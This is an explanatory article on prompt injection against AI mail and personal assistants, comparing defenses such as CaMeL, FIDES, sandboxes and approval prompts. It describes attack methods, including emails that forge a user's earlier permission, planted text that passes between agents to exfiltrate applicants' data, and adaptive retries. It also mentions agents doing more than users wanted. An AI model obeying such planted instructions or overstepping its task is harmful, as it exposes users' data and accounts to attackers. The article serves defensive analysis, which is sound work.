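Every defense still prevented a full leak after 25 rounds. An input filter combining fixed rules with a language model failed in round 39. Labeling the user's text as lower in priority than the developer's instructions worked until round 247. The attacker usually made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly obtained everything, so a test that stopped after 25 rounds would have missed the failures.

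Researchers detected no leaks in 15,000 attacks on a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. But they looked for leaks by searching replies for the exact secrets, nearly the same check the filter performed, so an encoded secret could have escaped both. Such a filter also has to be given the secret in advance, and most of the sensitive information in a mailbox isn't on any list.

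Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense relying on the model eventually broke. But when they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 5,000 attacks obtained only fragments of the instructions and none of the secrets. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defenses. The attacker in their tests also talked to the chatbot directly and saw every reply, an advantage that someone emailing a stranger's assistant usually lacks.

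### Why a low success rate may not be enough

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that attempts are independent. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 |
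| 1% | 63.4% | 69 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 14 |

At a success rate of 1%, which would look excellent in most tests, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would probably get through.

In the browser test with auto mode, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once.

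The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, so it often exaggerates the danger of simple repetition. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts a similar 38% for ten attempts, but 99% for 100.

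The gap arises because *p* varies from one situation to another. In an extreme case, a model might always fall for an attack in 5% of situations and never in the rest. The average success rate is 5%, but repeating the attack in the same situation doesn't change the outcome, so the chance of at least one success is still 5% after 100 attempts. In less extreme cases, the chance is between 5% and the formula's result.

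Adaptive retries, by contrast, raise *p* because the attacker learns from each failure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured this with an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their ordinary emails got it to send an unauthorized message in 0.67% of cases. An automated attacker then had up to 45 tries per case, in three series of 15, and revised its email after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, whereas 45 independent tries at a constant rate of 0.67% would succeed at least once in about 26%. Much of that gain came before any retry, since the attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time. The attacker had read the assistant's standing instructions and wrote its emails to fit them.

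Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know their target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. This argument works well for an agent that a company has built for itself, but it is weaker for a mass-market assistant, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practice on their own account. The victim's settings and saved memories will differ, and the provider might notice the practice, but the victim may receive only the finished email and none of the failed attempts.

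Attackers can also try many people once instead of one person many times. If an attacker emails a million users and each assistant has a 0.1% chance of being misled, the expected number of victims is 1,000. When the same model reads all the mail, the failures are correlated, which leaves this average unchanged but makes the number of victims vary more. One email might mislead hardly any assistants and the next a large share of them.

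### Can the model ever solve the problem?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The company still expected to reduce the risk substantially by finding attacks and responding to them quickly, according to The Decoder.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some risk would remain however good the model became. They begin with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether information should be shared depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a clinic may send test results to a patient but may not send the same results to the patient's employer.

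An attacker can lie about the facts an assistant relies on. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if the claim is true, but the same email is an attack if the claim is false. Training the model to ignore instructions in emails doesn't solve this problem, because the assistant still needs to find out whether the approval exists.

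The formal version compares two situations, one with a genuine approval and one with a forgery. Since they look the same to the assistant, it must act with the same probability *q* in both. It wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *q* and carries out the attack with probability *q*. These error rates add up to 1, so training can reduce one only by increasing the other.

Their experiment shows how an attacker can create such situations. The most successful trick was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The assistant had recognized a cruder email as an attack, but it treated the invented message as the user's own words. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

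The best reply to the argument is that an assistant can often check which of the two situations it is in. The assistant in the experiment could not, because it had only one email and one tool, which sent mail. An assistant with access to the whole mailbox could search the sent folder for the message its user had supposedly written, or ask the user. If a check distinguishes the two situations, the proof no longer applies to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and do not claim that indistinguishable pairs will always exist.

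Attacks that used persuasion without forged permission rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6, so its main weakness was accepting forged permission, which can at least sometimes be checked. Clear instructions from the user helped. In one test, a colleague's email combined a task that the assistant was allowed to do with a request to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, neither model sent any. The rate for GPT-5.2, an older model, fell from 65% to 12%.

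But an assistant can check only some claims. The head of department may have approved the refund in a corridor, leaving no record to search for, and attackers can choose claims of that kind. The need for such checks also supports part of the argument, because the missing evidence has to come from records or people outside the email. A more intelligent model would be better at noticing inconsistencies and deciding what to check, but it couldn't tell from the email alone whether an undocumented conversation took place.

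The argument therefore rules out perfect judgment from the text alone, a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. How much the remaining trade-off matters depends on the action. An assistant can trust most requests to confirm a meeting, because a wrong confirmation does the user little harm. It can distrust nearly every request to forward a sign-in code, because a user who really wants to pass one on can copy six digits by hand.

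## Designs that keep untrusted text from giving orders

Even if an assistant sometimes mistakes a forged approval for a genuine one, ordinary software can limit what happens next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must have no way to trigger a consequential action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

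### The planner and the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given the text of an email or web page. The other, the reader, processes that text and has no tools. When an email needs summarizing, the software gives it to the reader and stores the summary under a name, such as VAR1. The planner can use that name in a later tool call, and the software replaces it with the summary only when the call runs.

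A hostile email can still mislead the reader, but the reader can only return a misleading answer, which the planner never sees. In Rahman and Kim's test, an agent split this way kept 90% of its usefulness.

Splitting the planner from the reader doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false data. Suppose the planner has the reader find an email address in a message and then writes to that address. An attacker who puts a false address in the message can choose who receives the email without giving any orders.

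### CaMeL and the notes from yesterday's call

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that addresses this weakness. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A third component, the interpreter, runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy.

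In an invented example, Petra, the freelance translator, tells her assistant to "send Bob the notes from yesterday's call". She had organized the call and invited Bob, a client, and Carl, a subcontractor. During the call, Carl typed a hostile message into the chat, giving a false email address for Bob, misstating the price that Bob and Petra had agreed on, and asking for Petra's bank statements. The note-taking service saved the message with the notes.

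The planner sees only Petra's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes this program:

```
notes   = get_call_notes("yesterday")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
body    = ask_reader("Turn these notes into a short email.", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=body)
```

Carl's message can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before any model read the notes. The program has no line that fetches bank statements, so his request for them has no effect.

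The interpreter then runs the first three lines and labels the results. A value made from other values inherits their labels.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The program and the questions in it | Petra's request (trusted) | Anyone |
| `notes` | Call notes (untrusted) | Petra, Bob, Carl |
| `address` | The reader's answer, based on the notes (untrusted) | Petra, Bob, Carl |
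| `body` | The reader's answer, based on the notes (untrusted) | Petra, Bob, Carl |

The permitted readers are the people on the guest list, which Petra wrote herself.

Before the last line runs, the interpreter applies the policy for sending email. Suppose the policy allows an email if the user supplied the recipient's address, or if every recipient is allowed to read the body. If Carl has misled the reader, `address` contains an address that Petra did not supply and that is not on the guest list. Both conditions fail, so the interpreter blocks the call. If the reader finds Bob's real address instead, the second condition holds and the email goes out.

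Carl can still do some damage. If the address is right but the reader repeats his false price, Bob gets the wrong price in an email from Petra. Carl can also keep the notes from reaching Bob by getting the email blocked. He could have the notes sent to himself, because he is on the guest list. That matters little if the notes contain only what he heard on the call, but more if Petra added private remarks. A better program would take Bob's address from the guest list, but the price in the notes could still be false.

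Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach the same result for a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who can write to the calendar cannot change the recipient, but can change the email's text however they like.

### Letting the planner look

CaMeL's planner has to anticipate everything a task might need. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planner choose one tool call at a time and decide whether to look at untrusted text.

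Each value in FIDES has a label that says whether it is trusted and who may read it. If the software makes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, if Petra's assistant combines the call notes with a price list that only she and Bob may read, Carl may not read the result, even though he may read the call notes. This technique is called information-flow control, and computer scientists developed it decades before language models.

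When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can open the variable, but everything it produces afterwards counts as untrusted, so the policy blocks any later action that requires a trusted decision.

The planner can also act on a restricted answer from the reader. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. The reader first returns only yes or no, depending on whether it finds a request. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the date, time and guests, and passes them to the calendar without processing their contents. A stranger can then cause a calendar entry with false details, but cannot make the assistant do anything else.

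One yes-or-no answer gives an attacker very little influence, but ten can convey any one of 1,024 messages. A policy that treats such answers as harmless therefore needs to limit how many the planner may see. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their main tests, so the results below don't show how well restricted answers work.

### Simpler patterns and Meta's rule

CaMeL and FIDES are complex to implement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, some much simpler, and use CaMeL as their example of the fifth.

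| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can do very little |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
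| Dual LLM | A planner uses a reader's answers without seeing them | Corrupt the reader's answers |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that can call tools and readers | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search, but not the wording of the answer |

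The map-reduce pattern would work well for a request to send this month's invoices to an accountant. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, and another step emails the files that match. Instructions in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent to the accountant, but the attacker could have achieved the same result by writing a real invoice. Context minimization is mainly useful when the user has pasted in an attacker's text.

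Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to at most two of three properties in any session: processing untrusted inputs, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The limit applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file.

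Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. To comply, it could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any real private data, or send new messages only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The first option rules out mail from strangers and the second rules out the user's own mailbox, so most personal assistants are left with the third.

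Meta's rule applies to a whole session, while CaMeL tracks individual values. Petra's request involves all three properties, so Meta's rule would call for supervision. CaMeL can send the notes to Bob unsupervised because it has checked this particular email, and that check could arguably count as the "reliable means of validation" that Meta accepts in place of a person. Muse does much of its work in the background, and Meta admits that its rule fits poorly with background processes because approval prompts disrupt the work or achieve little.

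### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace (mail, calendar and files), the chat service Slack, a bank, and a travel agency. Testers plant instructions in the data, then count how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent and none on FIDES. When they switched off FIDES's policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open untrusted text and then carry on as before. Enforcing the policies on the basic agent also stopped every attack, but in most settings this reduced the share of tasks completed more than it did with FIDES.

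| Setting | Basic agent | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did badly in the travel setting partly because GPT-4o often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 68% of those tasks. Its complete success against attacks is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The developer of a real assistant doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

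CaMeL also completes fewer tasks with its policies on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran it three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, using GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of the 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. The sample is small, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own agent, RANDORI, which completed 36 runs with its checks on.

RANDORI first tests and revises its program on simulated tools until the program works, so errors caused by real, untrusted data can't influence how it rewrites the program. The planner can permit the program in advance to use a particular piece of untrusted data, such as a file with instructions for paying a bill. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both times by replacing the payment instructions in such a file. Removing these permissions blocked that attack but also reduced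 completed runs from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

In their analysis, the planner's isolation was also enough without any labels in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would not normally use. The defense depended on the labels only in the other 47.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents, because real products ask for approval before consequential actions while benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely. An agent with labels needs approval only when an action would break the policy. Their agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies and uses them to try to avoid policy violations. The table gives their AgentDojo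 results with GPT-5.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Part of Prudentia's advantage is that it can ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But a user who vouches for a hostile email approves everything in it, and the test assumed that users never make this mistake.

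These designs also need more computing. With GPT-4o, an average workspace task cost 1.0 cents on the basic agent with labels, 1.7 cents on FIDES and 3.9 cents on Prudentia. At 100 such tasks a day, an assistant would cost about $31 a month to run on the basic agent and $118 on Prudentia, well above the $20 that OpenAI charges for its cheapest plan with Dots. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost, and model prices change quickly. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower than filters or protective prompts because it writes longer programs.

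Better models seem to fail fewer tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the planner had to write its program before it saw the data, so the program couldn't add a step if a result showed that the task needed one.

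In an extended version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, even without data policies. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so this benchmark probably understates what CaMeL adds to a strong model.

### Holes in the enforcement

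The few attacks that got past CaMeL in that test all exploited how agents pass work to one another. In one demonstration, a user asks a central agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications over Slack. A database agent fetches the applications, which contain a planted instruction, and a notification agent sends the message. Each of the three agents has its own CaMeL planner.

The planted text passes harmlessly through the first two agents as a variable. The central agent then inserts the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats the whole request as the user's words. The planner then writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the applicants' data to an outside address.

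Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that contains the result of a tool call. With this design, no attack succeeded in 949 tests per model. A personal assistant with separate agents for mail and calendar, as in Google's Gemini, would need a similar way to keep data out of instructions.

An interpreter can also mislabel values. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL could treat the value as trusted. They also found that CaMeL can miss leaks through variables that a program leaves unchanged. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. A final value of "yes" reveals that the balance is not low, but CaMeL adds the secret label only when the program makes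 the change. This flaw is probably hard to exploit because an attacker can't write the planner's program, but it undermines the claim that the labels catch every leak.

A simpler design uses no labels and removes tools once the assistant has read something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to establish when this works. Suppose an assistant looks up its user's account number and then summarizes an email. If it can also fetch web pages, a hostile email can make it fetch a web address containing the account number. The software can prevent this by removing the fetching tool as soon as the assistant reads the email.

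If the software withdraws the tool one step after the agent reads the email, the attack can happen in between. Having the agent read the email before it looks up any new secrets doesn't prevent this, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

Dongol counts a disclosure as a leak only if the attacker could not have learned the same information from the same agent running a model that ignores planted instructions. If a user lets her assistant send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, sending it in response to a planted instruction is not a leak, because the attacker could have learned it by asking for a meeting. The proofs cover agents that follow a plan made in advance, but not agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes along, like the assistant that prepared its user for the supplier meeting.

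### Messages that contain the task

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a mail assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data. The tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark seem to support this view. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of its workspace tasks as requiring the planner to read a message or file before deciding what to do, compared with about 43% in the banking and Slack settings.

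However, benchmark tasks begin with a specific request from the user, and a lot of real mail arrives without one. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, the assistant answers an email with the information its sender wants, so the sender decides what the assistant looks up. They acknowledge that hidden text in such an email could make the assistant search for additional sensitive information and conceal it in the reply. An always-on assistant with only a broad standing instruction depends even more on strangers' messages to determine what it does.

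If a task consists of following someone else's instructions, a planner can satisfy the formal rules and still give that person control. Garby and colleagues saw this when they asked CaMeL, with its policies off, to read a file and do exactly what it said. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. Every action was in the program before CaMeL read the file, but whoever wrote the file decided which ones would run.

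Limiting the assistant to a short list of actions is a reasonable compromise for routine mail. In FIDES, the model that reads the email could choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email, and the policy would still check the recipients. A stranger's email could influence which action the model chose, but it couldn't add actions to the list. For anything else, the assistant would have to ask the user or leave the email alone.

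These designs can work well when the agent's next step doesn't depend on text written by strangers. Kolluri and colleagues tested browser agents that had to comment on or upvote posts containing planted instructions. The attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. Prudentia resisted every attack without asking for any approvals, and it completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every test.

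### False content and the choice of policies

None of these designs checks whether a statement is true. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email can make the reader produce an empty summary, so the user never learns about the other messages. A false invoice can mislead an assistant whose user has told it to pay according to the invoice. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL and RANDORI had the same problem with payment instructions in tests, which suggests a limit of the approach rather than a fault in one product. A system can use labels to require a second source for a new bank account number, but only if someone writes that rule.

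The rules are hard to write because the right answer depends on the situation. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without data policies partly because choosing among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Under that rule alone, Petra's assistant could not forward a client's invoice to her accountant. An exception for Petra's direct requests would solve this, but it would not help an assistant that forwards invoices while she is asleep.

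The developer must also decide which sources to trust, and one wrong decision can defeat the checks. If the developer classified call notes as Petra's own words, the false address that Carl typed into the chat would count as one she had supplied, and the interpreter would send him the notes.

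## Permissions, approvals and isolation

If a developer has trusted the wrong source, labels no longer protect Petra, but other limits still can. Her mail provider can refuse to send anything, she can say no when the assistant asks for approval, and a separate machine can keep a misled assistant away from her passwords. Muse and Dots depend heavily on such limits.

### Narrower permissions

OpenAI advises users to give an agent only the data it needs for a task, a principle that security engineers call least privilege. There are several ways to apply it to a personal assistant, but none prevents every attack.

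| Permission | What it prevents | What a misled assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail, but not send it | Emails to an attacker | Leak what it reads in another way, such as through a web address |
| Write drafts, but not send them | Emails that the user has not seen | Put false or private text in a draft that the user then sends |
| Use one folder | Access to everything else | Leak or damage whatever is in the folder |
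| Browse without logins | Actions in the user's accounts | Give a false answer, or leak private data it already holds |

Mail providers support some of these restrictions better than others. Gmail's permission for writing drafts also covers sending, so only the assistant's own software can enforce a draft-only rule. Microsoft separates the two for Outlook, although its permission for writing drafts also lets the assistant delete mail. Neither company offers a permission limited to a single mail folder. A developer can add software that passes on only one folder, but that software's access token still covers the whole mailbox.

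Folders on a computer are easier to separate. The virtual machine in Claude Cowork can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. Anthropic says the selected folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The no-delete mode helps prevent unwanted deletions, but it may not stop the assistant from overwriting a contract with incorrect text.

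Developers can also limit an agent by leaving out tools. The ChatGPT agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser cannot run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use other apps on the computer. In logged-out mode, it does not use the user's existing logins and needs specific approval to log in to an account, which OpenAI says reduces the risk of an attacker reaching the user's data. An agent can research a holiday while logged out, but it can't answer email.

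Users often can't choose freely among these options. When they connect Google apps to ChatGPT, they have to approve every permission it requests for each app, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting apps in ChatGPT*. They can connect Google Calendar without Gmail, but if ChatGPT requests permission to read and send mail, they can't let it only read. Muse does let users allow reading without sending.

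ChatGPT has its own permission settings for connected apps: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and, for some apps, "Allow all actions". OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that these settings determine only whether ChatGPT asks before using access the app already has, so they are not scopes. If a user connects Gmail with permission to send and then chooses "Allow read actions", ChatGPT still has the access it needs to send mail but is supposed to ask first.

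If an attacker takes over the software around the model, a mail provider that never granted the assistant permission to send email will still refuse to send it. A rule that the assistant must ask the user before sending works only while the software that asks is intact.

Read access also carries some risk, even without an attacker. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps in its web searches, so details from an email may reach a search service during ordinary use.

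### Muse at launch

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the system that Meta released on September 8. Meta designed it assuming that someone may be attacking the agent through the data it reads. Each user has a virtual machine in the cloud, with its own browser and storage. The agent runs inside that machine in a container, a walled-off part of the operating system with its own files and a restricted network connection. The container also holds the user's working files and every program the agent runs. Administrator rights inside the container give only ordinary rights outside it.

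The real credentials are on the same virtual machine but outside the container. So are the classifiers that inspect text going to and from the model, and Sentinel, a separate process that checks what the agent tries to send out. In simplified form, an email from Petra to Bob would go through these steps:

1. The agent writes the email and requests that it go out. In place of Petra's mail credential it has only a surrogate token, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi.
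2. The request goes to Sentinel, because the design gives the agent no other way to reach the outside world.
3. Sentinel checks the request and asks Petra directly whether to send the email.
4. If she agrees, software outside the container supplies the real credential, and the mail provider sends the message.

Sentinel needs to send the question to Petra directly, because a misled agent relaying it could misdescribe the email or report an approval she never gave.

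Keeping credentials away from the agent prevents their theft, but an attacker can still misuse them through the agent. A thief could have used the credentials from the Manus experiment on another computer at any time. Someone who misleads Muse gets no credentials and has to work through Muse for each action, so their access ends when the user stops the assistant. Until then, the assistant can still read the user's mail, including any sign-in codes.

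Claude Cowork separates credentials in a similar way. The credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a single-session token with fewer permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's login. Cowork's agent originally ran entirely inside the virtual machine, as Muse's does. Anthropic later moved the part that calls the model outside, because Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the programs that Claude writes still run inside the machine.

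Meta doesn't present Muse as safe from attack. Sheasha writes that it "can and will still make mistakes" and that attackers will sometimes target it through the data it reads. Meta expects the safety systems to make mistakes rarer and less damaging. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injections occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before the launch.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the purpose-built parts of such a design need the most attention. The standard isolation software in its products has been dependable, but the allow-list program it wrote itself failed in the Cowork case. Sentinel is also new and purpose-built, and nearly everything in Muse's design depends on it.

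### Dots

Each dot also has its own computer, with what OpenAI calls a protected workspace. The user connects apps, sets goals and defines what the dot may do on its own. Custom Rules let the user add preferences. A separate check runs before the dot acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

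A Custom Rule's protection against an attacker depends on what enforces it. If the rule is only text that the dot's model reads, a hostile email can lead the model to break it, as with any other instruction. If the separate check also applies the rule, the email has to get past both. This is safer, but both may fail on the same attacks, as the model and the probes apparently did in the coding tests of Claude.

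A dot opens websites in what OpenAI calls the cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers and shares no logins with the browser on the user's device. By default, it asks before opening a new site. Users can instead choose "Auto approve", which has ChatGPT review the address and ask only if the site seems unsafe, or "Always allow", which OpenAI does not recommend.

Since December 2, a dot can also sign in to some websites with the user's saved passwords. The login can come from ChatGPT's password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on the user's phone, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves, and OpenAI says the password never reaches the model.

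Users can also type a password into a form that sends it straight to the cloud browser. Before the form appears, another model checks the request for signs of phishing, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. These measures don't protect a password that a user pastes into the chat.

A dot is supposed to ask the user before it makes a payment or a booking. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to take over the browser and do it personally. Xcelcor compiled these rules from OpenAI's help pages and did not test them on an account, so its summary does not show how reliably dots follow them.

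OpenAI acknowledges that its defenses reduce the risk from hidden instructions but do not eliminate it. Its *Elevated Risk labels* says that some network features carry risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI puts a warning label on these features and excludes them from its standard warranties.

Users currently can't view, edit or delete a dot's individual memories, so someone who suspects that an email planted a false bank account number weeks ago has no list to check. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but the dot keeps those it already has. The only remaining option is apparently to delete the whole dot, along with everything useful it has learned.

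### What Meta and OpenAI can read

Giving each user a separate machine protects users from one another, but does much less to protect them from the company that runs the machines. Meta has made privacy a selling point for Muse, and *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) calls this a major shift for a company built on extensive use of customer data. But Meta can apparently still read users' data in the launch version, so staff access seems to depend on company rules and internal controls.

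Sheasha writes that "limited data" leaves the virtual machine for telemetry (reports on how the system is running) and inference (running the model). Inference can require sending a lot of data. If Petra's assistant reads a letter from her clinic, the software has to send the letter to the model. Encrypted storage would not change this, since a computer has to decrypt the letter before the model can process it.

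OpenAI may use information from connected apps to train its models if a personal user has left on the setting "Improve the model for everyone". Xcelcor reports that the setting also covers the actions a dot takes. OpenAI does not train on business customers' information from connected apps by default.

Turning off the training setting stops OpenAI from training on a user's data, but OpenAI can still read that data. Even temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, may be kept for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Those copies would be of little use for safety unless a person or program could read them. An insider or a court order could therefore expose more about a user than their visible chat history shows.

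### What a user can judge from an approval prompt

Approval prompts are supposed to give the user the final decision on what the assistant does. They work best when they show enough information to tell a good action from a bad one, but often they show only part of what the user needs.

| The assistant asks to... | The user can check | The user usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | The recipient and the wording | Whether the address came from the real Bob or from a hostile message |
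| Open a web page | The name of the site | Whether a long string in the address contains private data |
| Create a calendar event | The title and time | Which outsiders can read the event |
| Sign in to a shop | The site's address | What the assistant will do there next week |
| Run a command | Very little, without technical knowledge | What the command will do to the user's files |

In the earlier example, Carl's message gave a false address for Bob. A prompt would show Petra that address, and she would catch the fraud if she remembered Bob's real one. If Carl had instead misstated the price, she might notice the error in the draft, because she had agreed on the price herself. The prompt helps in both cases only because Petra has information the assistant lacks.

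The simplest test of an action is whether the user asked for it. This works quite well for an assistant that acts only on request, but less well for one that makes its own suggestions. In OpenAI's television example, the user never asked for a refund, and the prompt to start one is meant to be unsolicited. A user who has learned to welcome unsolicited prompts has less reason to be suspicious when a hostile email causes one.

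Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval because most of its users are programmers who can read a command. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic did not expect its users to judge commands, so it relied on the fixed boundary of a virtual machine.

An approval prompt can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. The program processed files from a new folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by having the program ask first.

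### Repetition

Anthropic found in its Claude Code usage records that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. It reports that signs of fatigue appeared within weeks, and that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful person would have approved those too. It also does not show whether the 7% that users refused included the dangerous ones. A better test would mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users refused.

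Anthropic's first remedy was to reduce approval prompts by running Claude Code in a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can change files in the user's project but has no network access by default. Most actions in the sandbox can do little harm, so they no longer need the user's approval, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

Eliminating harmless prompts can also make each remaining prompt more likely to come from an attack. If one prompt in 1,000 comes from an attack and the sandbox eliminates 840 of the harmless ones, the attack is one of the 160 that remain. That is still a small share, but a user who sees 16 prompts a week instead of 100 has more time to read each one.

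Sandboxing probably can't reduce a mail assistant's approval questions as much. Changing a file in a sandbox is safe because the effects stay inside, but an email is meant to be sent out. Prudentia's benchmark results suggest that labels may be a better way to reduce the number of questions.

Anthropic later replaced many prompts with auto mode, which catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behavior, where Claude does more than the user wanted. Auto mode misses about one case in six, but unlike a person approving prompts, it isn't affected by fatigue. The 83% figure doesn't measure how well it stops attackers.

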